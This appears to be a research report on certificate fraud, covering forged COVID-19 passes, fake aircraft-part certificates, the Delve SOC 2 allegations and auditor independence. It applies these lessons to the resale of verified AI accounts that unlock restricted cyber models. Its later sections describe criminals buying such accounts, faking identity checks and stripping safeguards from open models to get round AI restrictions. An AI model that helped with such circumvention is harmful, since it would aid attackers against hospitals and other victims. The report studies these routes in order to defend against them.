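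A seller could advertise a valid certificate without being able to make one. One listing, at $405, displayed a valid French certificate. The researchers traced its owner, who had posted it publicly for professional reasons. The seller's account was ten days old and had no sales, so the seller had probably copied the image to attract customers.

Many of the other offers may have been scams. Most listings had no reviews or sales history, and some sites sold every product at the same price. The vendor shops also demanded direct payment, while the marketplaces held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. A seller on the messaging app Telegram told Dunn that "inside people" could add her to the British health service's database, but wanted £200 before providing any proof. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist Dunn interviewed, thought better security would not bother scammers, who can pretend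 to sell anything.

For these reasons, the number of listings is a poor guide to the number of certificates sold. So is the size of Telegram groups. Dunn found one with 111,000 members, but not all of them necessarily bought a certificate. The closest thing to a sales figure comes from the €250 shop, whose video briefly showed a dashboard with over 1,700 sales and more than $450,000 in revenue. These figures are consistent with the shop's prices, but the sellers filmed the dashboard themselves and could have made them up.

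Georgoulias and colleagues did not find out how the working forgeries were made. Most sellers claimed to have hacked a hospital or health organisation, or to have a contact in one. Both claims are plausible given the cases in France and Germany, but scammers with no working forgeries to sell would make the same claims.

### How common was the fraud?

France reported the largest official count of fake passes. By 20 December 2021, police had detected 182,000 since the summer, or about one for every 370 people, and opened 400 investigations, some involving health professionals, according to Euronews' *French police have detected 182,000 fake COVID passes in six months* (2021). The government had put the figure at 110,000 three days earlier, so the count depended heavily on when and how officials compiled it. One member of parliament told the Assemblée nationale during its session *Lutte contre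 la fraude aux passes sanitaires* that the true number was probably much higher, because the total included only proven fraud.

German police recorded far fewer cases, but the number rose sharply. Cases of using a false health certificate rose from 70 in 2019 to 4,541 in 2021, according to federal statistics cited by Fritsch. Cases of issuing one, an offence that applies to doctors and other medical staff, rose from 85 to 1,693. These offences also cover documents such as sick notes, so not every case concerned a vaccination. In Thuringia, recorded cases of forging or using false vaccination cards and health certificates rose from 428 in 2021 to 1,715 in 2022, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Fälschung oder Nutzung gefälschter oder verfälschter Impfausweise oder Gebrauch unrichtiger Gesundheitszeugnisse* (2024).

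The timing suggests that the privileges drove the fraud. Bremen's police recorded two offences between January 2020 and September 2021. They then recorded 9 in October, 48 in November and 99 in December, as the city restricted more places to people who were vaccinated, recovered or, in some cases, tested. Liad Mizrachi, a security researcher who followed the Telegram market, told Dunn that offers appeared as soon as a country announced such restrictions. The model in the previous section predicts this pattern when V rises. But some of the increase must be due to pharmacists and police looking harder for fraud by then.

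The Commission, by contrast, described only "a small number" of fraudulently issued EU certificates, typically the work of individual employees of authorised issuers. Both this description and the French count can be true, because the Commission was discussing certificates with valid signatures, while the French figure may include crude fakes and borrowed passes. Dividing the 182,000 French cases by the 1.72 billion certificates issued across the EU gives about 0.01%, which makes the fraud look rarer than it was, because the total includes half a billion test certificates and many people held several certificates each. The share of guests with a false certificate would be more useful to a restaurant owner.

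Police figures don't show how many people forged or misused COVID-19 certificates, because they leave out everyone who wasn't caught. When members of Bavaria's parliament asked how many fake vaccination cards had gone undetected, the state government replied that it could not give a valid estimate.

Anonymous surveys might do better. Boskovic, Puente-López and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of feigning and concealment of Covid-19 infections*, asked 463 people in 21 countries about a related kind of deception. 14% admitted pretending to have COVID-19, mostly to stay at home or get sick leave, and 12% admitted hiding an infection. 28% knew someone who had faked an infection, and 51% knew someone who had concealed one. Lying about one's COVID-19 status was evidently common when it was useful and easy. But buying a forged certificate takes more effort and carries more risk than phoning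 in sick, so the rate for certificates may have been much lower.

### Did people infect themselves to get a certificate?

The Czech folk singer Hana Horká died of COVID-19 in January 2022. Her son said she had caught the virus on purpose because recovery would let her into places that were closed to unvaccinated people.

No one knows how many others tried this. Someone who catches the virus deliberately gets a real positive test, so the recovery certificate is accurate and the issuer has no reason to be suspicious. Recovery certificates made up about 3% of the EU total, and most of their holders presumably caught the virus by accident.

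Phelan and Voo and colleagues were right that certificates could give people an incentive to become infected, but they were considering a scheme in which infection was the only way to earn one. The schemes that governments adopted weakened this incentive considerably. Once vaccines were available, an injection gave the same privileges at much less risk, and in many cases a negative test did too. Deliberate infection then appealed mainly to people who objected to the vaccine itself, and they could also buy a forgery.

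### How much forgery can a scheme tolerate?

In *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he could have faked his own American paper vaccination card in minutes, but that cheats did not worry him. He argued that a health measure works if most people follow the rules, and that a cheat-proof scheme would be too expensive and take away too much liberty and privacy. He also thought that every arrest for forgery would discourage other people from trying. Educated Guesswork likewise suggests that if there were only a few false EU certificates, ignoring them might be easier than inconveniencing many legitimate holders.

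A rough calculation with invented numbers supports this for a restaurant. Suppose 1 in 100 guests with a real certificate is infectious, because vaccines don't fully prevent infection, and 3 in 100 cheats are. If all 100 guests are honest, the restaurant should expect one infectious guest. If two of them are cheats, it should expect 1.04, a difference hardly anybody would notice. If 20 are cheats, it should expect 1.4, which is 40% more than if all were honest.

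A forged certificate does more damage when the real one is a reliable sign of safety. If vaccination had prevented all infections, two cheats would have raised the expected number from zero to 0.06, a larger increase than the 0.04 in the first example.

The harm also depends on who cheats and where they go. Schneier's argument works best if the cheats are scattered among healthy people who can cope with an infection. *COVID-19 Health Passes*, a review of the ethics of such schemes, reports that a woman in New Jersey sold several hundred fake vaccination cards at $200 each, including to hospital and nursing home staff. An infectious nurse in a care home can do far more harm than an infectious diner. Buyers may also be clustered, since sellers looked for customers in anti-vaccination groups.

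The evidence for deterrence is unclear. Recorded cases kept rising in Bremen and Thuringia while the police were investigating, but this could be because the police found a larger share of the fraud. Schneier also overstates how much privacy people must give up for better security. He contrasts paper cards with apps linked to central databases and with mass surveillance, but the EU certificate made altered codes easy to detect without revealing to the issuing country where people had used their certificates.

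Schneier makes an exception for attacks with catastrophic effects, such as launching nuclear missiles. For these he wants security that stops every bad actor, even if it is a nuisance for everyone else. A forgery rate of 0.1% would be trivial in a restaurant, but it could be dangerous if the certificates gave 10,000 people access to something that a single person could use to cause a disaster. Ten of them would hold false certificates, and if each had an independent 5% chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

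By analogy, a few false certificates among vendors of customer-service chatbots might be tolerable, because each bad chatbot harms a limited number of customers and its mistakes tend to be noticed. This reasoning does not apply to certificates for access to an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid.

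## How have product and company safety certificates been faked?

Most people who misused COVID-19 certificates wanted to travel or eat out. Product and company certificates are a closer comparison for AI, because a business often cannot make a sale without one. A British trader in aircraft parts forged such certificates. In the United States, customers of a startup called Delve have accused it of helping companies get real certificates with hardly any checking. Many of Delve's clients sold AI products.

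### Forged papers for aircraft engine parts

An airline can't tell whether an engine part is airworthy by looking at it, so it relies on an authorised release certificate, which guarantees that the part is. From January 2019 to July 2023, a company called AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 parts with forged certificates, according to the UK Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. The sales brought in £6.9 million. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

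The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from his home in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer and made false shipping records suggesting that AOG had bought the parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names were used to sign documents and email customers, so a buyer who questioned the paperwork could have received a reply from an invented employee.

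The fraud ended in 2023, when an airline asked Safran whether one of the certificates was real. Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at TAP, the Portuguese airline. Safran said it was fake. Regulators in the UK, the US and the EU issued alerts about every part AOG had sold, although about a tenth of its revenue did not come from the fraud. Airlines grounded planes, and they and the manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had cost.

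These losses would have occurred even if the parts had been in perfect condition, because the false records alone made them unairworthy, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026).

Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. The maximum sentence was ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

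One question to a manufacturer stopped a fraud that had lasted four and a half years. If buyers had asked about one part in every thousand, chosen at random, the first query would have come after about 1,000 parts on average. But the forms looked fine, and a buyer who checked would have done the work alone while every airline benefited. A digital signature like the one on the EU's COVID-19 certificates would also have exposed the alterations, if somebody had checked it.

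In AI, the equivalent might be a reseller who edits a developer's test report before showing it to a bank. The bank could catch this by asking the developer or the testing firm for the original. This check is much less useful when whoever issued the report is at fault.

### What is in a SOC 2 report?

Companies that sell software to other companies usually have to show that they protect their customers' data. In the US they often do this with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on their security controls, such as staff background checks, encrypted laptops and tested backups. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the criteria and opened a consultation on changing them in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 report is technically an opinion, but buyers use it as a certificate.

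In the report, the company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that all this is accurate. The accountant decides how to test each control, records the result and writes the overall opinion. A "type II" report covers how well the controls worked over a period, such as three months.

The report is valuable because of this division of labour. If the company or its consultant writes the accountant's conclusions, the buyer is reading the company's opinion of itself under the accountant's signature. Such a report is what is called here an improperly issued certificate.

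### The allegations against Delve

MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. They said its AI could get a company through security audits in days instead of months. The well-known startup investor Y Combinator backed Delve, and investors valued it at $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, a group of customers published a much longer set of accusations under a pseudonym, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*. They said that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking. The group is anonymous and plainly angry with Delve, but it also published the leaked files, so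 other people can test many of its claims.

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, but some were drafts or tests, so there were fewer than 494 customers. The group found an awkward sentence about security software in 493 of the reports. Another sentence, which makes little sense in English, also appeared in 493. Each sentence was therefore in 99.8% of the reports, but this doesn't mean that 99.8% of their text was identical.

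The shared text alone doesn't prove much, because using a template for a client's part of the report could be lazy without being dishonest. Delve blamed standard industry templates, and even its accusers accept that some competitors help clients write the description of their systems.

Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the client had filled in the description of its business. Delve's staff had apparently tested the software by typing nonsense such as "sdf" for a company name, and it produced an auditor's opinion on "sdf".

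The leak included 259 type II reports, all with the same test results. In every one, the auditor had been unable to test whether the company deleted the data of departing customers, because no customers had left. The reports also recorded that no company had suffered a security incident or made significant changes among its key staff. A template can explain why auditors used the same words, but not why 259 companies had the same outcomes. A small company could keep all its customers for three months, but if each company had a 99% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 would do so is only about 7%. At 95%, it is about two in a million.

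Delve told at least one client that a draft was just a starting point. The group compared drafts with final reports for several companies, including the AI startup Cluely, and says they differed only in the auditor's digital signature. If this is true of most of the reports, the drafts were already complete, contrary to what Delve told the client.

The evidence against the audit firms is more mixed. According to the group, more than 99% of Delve's recent clients had used one of two firms, which presented themselves as American but operated from India. An auditor in Delhi can do honest work, so the location matters only if Delve misled clients about it. The group also says that a director of one firm offered to arrange a SOC 2 report and a second security certificate for less than $2,000 in total, but the writer has not made that conversation public, so nobody else can check it. Stronger evidence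 comes from a report with one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

#### One client's experience

The account from the lead writer's own company shows how a customer can go from being deceived to taking part in the deception. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certificate and a penetration test (a simulated attack by experts). Delve's software then offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and the company accepted them. The company also adopted security policies it knew were untrue, because nobody had time to rewrite them.

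Some customers accepted the report without reading it. Others asked for the results of the penetration test, which had never taken place, and the company lost several deals while it tried to catch up. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that buyers are most likely to accept improper certificates when they want a document for their files more than information.

#### Denials and concessions

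Delve's founders deny the fraud. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), they called the leak "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April 2026, and Kaushik complained of fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. Delve said an internal investigation found evidence that the attacker had posed as a customer, according to Infinity Compliance.

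Even if correct, this would show how someone obtained the files, not whether they are genuine. In a December email to clients, which the accusers reproduce, Kaushik had acknowledged that "human error" made public a document that linked to draft audit reports.

According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company also removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network and offered free re-audits. The same summary quotes Kaushik as saying that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is an admission of poor quality but not of fraud.

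| Allegation | Evidence the accusers published | Delve's response |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' audit reports were open to the public | Copies of the spreadsheet and reports | Blamed human error in December and a malicious actor in April |
| The reports came from a single template | The same odd sentences in almost all 494 files | Standard templates, which are only starting points |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Opinions in half-empty drafts, identical results in 259 reports | Denied that its reports were fraudulent |
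| Auditors signed without checking | Drafts that match final reports, a mismatched licence number | First told clients their reports were valid, later dropped some audit firms |
| Delve supplied false evidence | Screenshots and clients' accounts | Called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and data out of context |

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, wrote in an internal message that it had asked Delve's founders to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The removal is weak evidence about the audits, because by then Delve was also accused of taking open-source software from another Y Combinator company and selling it as its own. Delve replied that the licence allowed this and that it had rebuilt much of the software.

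#### The effect on AI companies

Inc. reports that three AI companies said they were moving to Delve's competitors: Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps with AI; Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software; and 11x, which sells AI sales agents. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many language models, had just suffered a malware incident. Its chief technology officer said it would get certified again through a competitor and choose its own independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*.

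The dispute has also reached the courts indirectly, through lawsuits that several people filed against Mercor over a data breach. Mercor pays gig workers to train AI for clients such as Meta. One of the lawsuits, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io*, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, Berrie AI, according to Compliance Hub. Delve had previously certified Berrie's compliance with certain industry standards, according to a news report reposted on corrmag.

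A security incident at a certified company doesn't show that its certificate was improper, since companies with honest audits get hacked too. No court appears to have decided whether Delve or the audit firms falsified anything. The AOG case ended with a guilty plea, but the claims against Delve are still allegations, though fairly strong documents support some of them.

If the main allegations are true, they matter for AI certificates even though SOC 2 concerns ordinary data security. The buyers were often evaluating AI products, and real audit firms had signed the reports, so a call to the auditor would have confirmed that a report was authentic.

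### Who pays the issuer?

In most of these schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients will lose business to a more lenient one. A lax issuer also attracts the applicants who most need leniency, as Edelman found with TRUSTe's privacy seal. A service that advertises compliance in ten hours of work might attract companies with poor security in the same way, although nobody seems to have measured this for Delve.

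AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, has a more complicated version of the problem. AIUC wrote the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. The vendor picks one of the approved auditors, which collects the other evidence and writes the report. The security writer Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The article compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where the companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that rated them. This contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

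AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated, but an insurer cares about the claims it expects to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm the agents cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC would earn $40,000 in fees and premiums from a doubtful agent that has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage in the next year. If the policy covers all the damage, AIUC should expect to pay $50,000 in claims, so it would do better to refuse the certificate or charge more. If the policy pays at most $500,000, the expected claims fall to $25,000 and the certificate is profitable, but the victims would bear the other $500,000 of any damage.

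The founders' argument is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate losses that a policy fully covers, such as refunds a chatbot promises to customers who aren't owed them. It is weaker for rare disasters, and would also be weaker if many vendors took the certificate without the insurance or if AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It might bring some of the accountancy profession's discipline to AIUC-1, but somebody needs to check whether auditors follow the profession's rules on independence. Those rules already required auditors to be independent and to draw their own conclusions, and Delve's accusers say this made no difference.

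### A trial with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as with SOC 2.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose about half of the plants at random for a new system. The other plants carried on as before. The new system made several changes:

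- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever the readings showed.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated some of the measurements. The researchers called these visits "back-checks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

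Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

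The plants' pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This matters because certification is supposed to change what it measures. Plants had more reason to cut their emissions once they could no longer count on a favorable reading.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much the random assignment, the central fund or the back-checks achieved alone. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit.

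The other difficulty is that a chimney's emissions can be measured against a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how easily an attacker may mislead an AI agent. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree, and a back-check would not show which of them was right. (An AI system can also pass a weak test that was run honestly, which a later section covers.) For automated tests, though, back-checks might be easier than in Gujarat. A second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model, whereas the engineers had to visit a factory whose emissions changed from day to day.

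Some people propose similar funding for AI. Many AI assessors are small organisations that depend financially on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently either test their own systems or choose the outside evaluator. The evidence from Gujarat for this idea is better than the evidence for most AI policy proposals. But random assignment would be difficult in a field with few qualified assessors, especially if a test needs a specialist in biological weapons or computer security.

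### What should an AI auditor have to prove?

AI companies can't solve the problem just by publishing more, because many details about safety and security are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore need somebody who can see the private evidence, check the company's claims against it and report honestly.

Leading developers accepted part of this in a White House accord on 29 September 2026, which commits them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. But the accord does not define who is qualified to do this or what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A quick look by a firm that helped design a developer's controls could therefore satisfy the accord, just as a thorough examination would. Desai runs Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved for AIUC-1, so stricter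 qualifications would probably be good for her business, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review. Desai also wants them to be free to publish findings the developer dislikes. Of these measures, outside review would be the closest to a back-check and would have been the most likely to catch a batch of identical reports.

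Researchers and evaluators made more specific demands in an open letter that month, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter is about evaluators who would work inside AI companies, with access to their systems, training and safeguards. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control and to be paid no more for a favourable result. They would exclude any organisation that an AI company owns or governs, or that does other significant business with one. They also want each company to have several evaluators, who could say openly where they disagree. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 people signed, and that California's governor had asked a group of experts whether to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

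A ban on payment for good results would not remove every reason to please the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in a longer set of independence rules from the same forum. The rules' employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. A competitor of the developer could control the evaluator as long as the ownership was disclosed. Donors to an evaluator can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

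Better drafting could close most of these gaps. But Bak-Coleman also notes that an evaluator may go easy on a developer to be invited back. An evaluator cannot fix this with its own rules, because the developer decides who gets access. Someone else would have to choose the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Bak-Coleman goes further, describing the evaluations as clearly captured by the industry. The gaps make such capture possible, but they don't show that any particular evaluator has softened a finding.

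An independent auditor can still check the wrong things. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The article warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks and the harms that affect the most people, and could protect AI companies more than the public. Desai therefore also asks that reports state what the assessor left out. A bank buying a chatbot could then see, for example, that the auditor tested whether it leaks account numbers but never asked it for financial advice.

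## Are accounts that unlock restricted AI models being resold?

An AI provider admits a vetted user to a verified access tier by changing the user's account, without issuing a paper certificate. The provider both grants access and checks who has it, so showing a forged document to anyone else is useless, and a cheat has to get hold of an account with access.

People on criminal forums advertise accounts that unlock restricted AI models for sale, and one forum user claims to have paid for one. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a purchased account worked. The resale of ordinary AI accounts, which carry the usual restrictions, is much larger and better documented.

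### Why security professionals get fewer restrictions

Suppose a hospital's security engineer hears about a flaw in its patient-record software. To find out whether the flaw is dangerous, she asks an AI model to write a program that exploits it. A criminal who wants the records might send the same request. If the model treats everyone the same way, it either leaves the hospital guessing about the danger or helps the criminal too.

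OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic similarly says it has its programme because many security professionals do legitimate work that overlaps with the requests its safeguards block.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic calls its programme the Cyber Verification Program and divided it into three tiers in October. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

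| Tier | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What the tier unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, account security | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its intended use | Models trained for security research, including writing exploits |
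| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of the team's experience, and a declaration that it does background checks | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development |
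| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Access tiers can differ greatly in which requests the models complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The test measures whether the models comply with requests, not the quality of their help.

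An individual's Blue account would therefore be of little use to a criminal who wanted the most dangerous assistance. It still has some value because Blue removed OpenAI's outer layer of screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that layer also blocks less extreme requests. On the newer GPT-6.2 models, Blue does not reduce refusals.

A company can also use one certificate to help it get another. Before Anthropic grants Red Team Access to a company's own testing team, the team must prove that the company has a security programme, and a current SOC 2 type II report is one of the accepted proofs. If the accusations against Delve are true, some of these reports were very weak evidence of security. A bad report would not be enough on its own, though, because Anthropic also requires the name of the team's lead and evidence of its members' qualifications or work.

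### Offers of verified accounts on criminal forums

The direct evidence of resale comes from *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review by the cybersecurity company ReliaQuest. In one thread, a user complained that even the smartest model was useless if its restrictions got in the way. The user wrote that the only stable option was a programme like OpenAI's trusted access with GPT-5.5, or Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.8. Several others asked how to get such an account, and one claimed to have already paid someone $500 for access.

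A seller then advertised verified accounts on several threads, gradually raising the asking price from $140 to $600 and citing "high demand". The seller also claimed to offer ordinary access to many models at 80% off, and welcomed customers who wanted to run self-replicating AI agents for malicious purposes.

ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims. An asking price doesn't show that an account was sold, and a seller can raise it to make buyers hurry. It is also unclear whether the buyer who paid $500 received a working account. Many sellers of COVID-19 certificates were probably scammers, and the same is true of at least some sellers of AI accounts. Researchers at Okta, a company that makes login software, found a vendor offering an account with an AI video service for $40. The vendor falsely promised that the free trial would turn into a paid membership, and a well-known criminal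 forum had already banned this vendor for cheating customers.

The demand is more credible than the supply, because several people asked for accounts and had nothing to sell. The models named in the thread were current in mid-2026, so it probably predates the stricter rules both companies introduced that autumn, and the prices may be out of date.

If the seller did have accounts, a real security researcher might have sold a login, or a thief might have stolen it. In both cases the account is a diverted certificate. Someone might instead have passed the identity check with false details, which makes the account a false positive. ReliaQuest did not establish which of these happened, if any did.

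### The larger trade in ordinary accounts

In a study published in August 2026, Okta looked at sellers who offer AI access at 70–90% below the official price. Their customers mostly want to save money or to use a model that is unavailable where they live.

A service called Poison Claude sells cheap access to Anthropic's models. The customer pays in cryptocurrency and receives an API key, a string of characters that software sends with each request to identify the account. The key works only on Poison Claude's own server, which forwards each prompt to Anthropic's models through one of a pool of accounts and passes the answer back. According to its website, the service bought accounts that held free credit for new cloud customers and charged 5–15% of the official price. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent registrations.

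The operators accidentally left a status page public, and it showed 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits meant for startups and also had fewer than 1,000 users.

Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger. People in China often cannot use the leading American models directly, because China blocks them or the providers do not offer them there. Okta cites an investigation by the blog ChinaTalk into "transfer" or "relay" stations, which sell access through Taobao and Telegram. The operators can read everything that passes through their stations, and ChinaTalk identified customers' prompts as another important source of income for them. They may also swap in a cheaper model without telling customers.

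Other sellers steal accounts. Okta's researchers analysed data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). The data included dozens of working API keys, and thousands of working session tokens that keep users logged in to the websites of major technology and AI companies. The victims pay for the stolen usage. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and one organisation received a bill for nearly $1 million.

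| What is for sale | Why people buy it | Does it reduce the model's restrictions? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through pooled free credits | Price | No | Working services and exposed user counts |
| Access through Chinese relay stations | Regional bans, and price | No | ChinaTalk's investigation, as Okta reports it |
| Stolen accounts and keys | Price, and hiding the user's identity | Not usually | Stolen data and victims' bills |
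| Verified defender accounts | Fewer restrictions | Yes, if the account is real | Forum posts, asking prices and one buyer's claim |

These motives matter because a measure that reduces one trade may not affect another. If Anthropic halved its prices, Poison Claude would lose customers, but someone who wants help breaking into a bank would still want a verified account.

Even accounts with the usual restrictions can be useful to criminals, because a reseller may hide where a request came from. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some victims suffered outages and others had their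 systems compromised.

The statement is good evidence that attackers use resold access, but it does not show how many did so or how many used open models, and it does not mention verified accounts. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), so many of these attackers may not have needed a verified account.

### Why free models limit the price

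Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can cut off their access. People also share versions with the safeguards removed. ReliaQuest found that criminals were increasingly choosing these models over the leading commercial ones because they cared more about reliability and control than the best performance.

Open models can already do real damage. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui also said, according to Johnson, that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome.

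In the earlier model of cheating, V for a verified account is only what the account adds over the best free alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal expects to make $1,000 with a restricted model and $700 with an open one, after paying for the computer. The account is then worth at most $300. If there is a 50% chance that the provider closes the account before it becomes useful, the criminal should pay no more than $150. If a better open model then raises the alternative to $900, the limit falls to $50.

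The gap in ability between open and restricted models may be closing. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But OpenAI has since released stronger restricted models, and each release can widen the gap again. Prices for verified accounts should therefore jump after a major release and fall as open models catch up, although nobody seems to have tracked these prices long enough to check.

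Restrictions can be useful even if some criminals get around them. ReliaQuest points out that criminals who give up on the leading models and use weaker ones do lower-quality work.

### What the remedies cost honest users

#### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that this check covered the organisation, not each user. Individuals who apply for Daybreak now go through a government ID check, further identity checks and checks of signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

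An identity check makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts or to return under another name after a ban. It is much less useful against a real researcher who passes honestly and then sells the login, though the provider does know whom to ban. ReliaQuest also found forum users discussing ways to pass identity checks fraudulently, and some may succeed.

For honest users, the main drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. *153 Million Driver License Images Offered on Dark Web* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 criminals offered for sale more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, probably stolen from the ID-scanning company IDScan.net. The theft shows what can happen when a company collects identity documents, though it has no known connection to the AI companies' checks. Some honest people also can't pass the checks because of their nationality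 or papers, which a later section covers.

#### Credentials tied to a device

An account holder can quickly sell a password to many people. To make this harder, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that often looks like a USB stick. The key uses a secret that never leaves the device, so the owner can't copy it. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, then gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help page.

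The owner could still mail the key to a buyer, but only to one buyer at a time. The key also protects only the login. Kirk warns that a thief who steals a session token after login can use the account without logging in.

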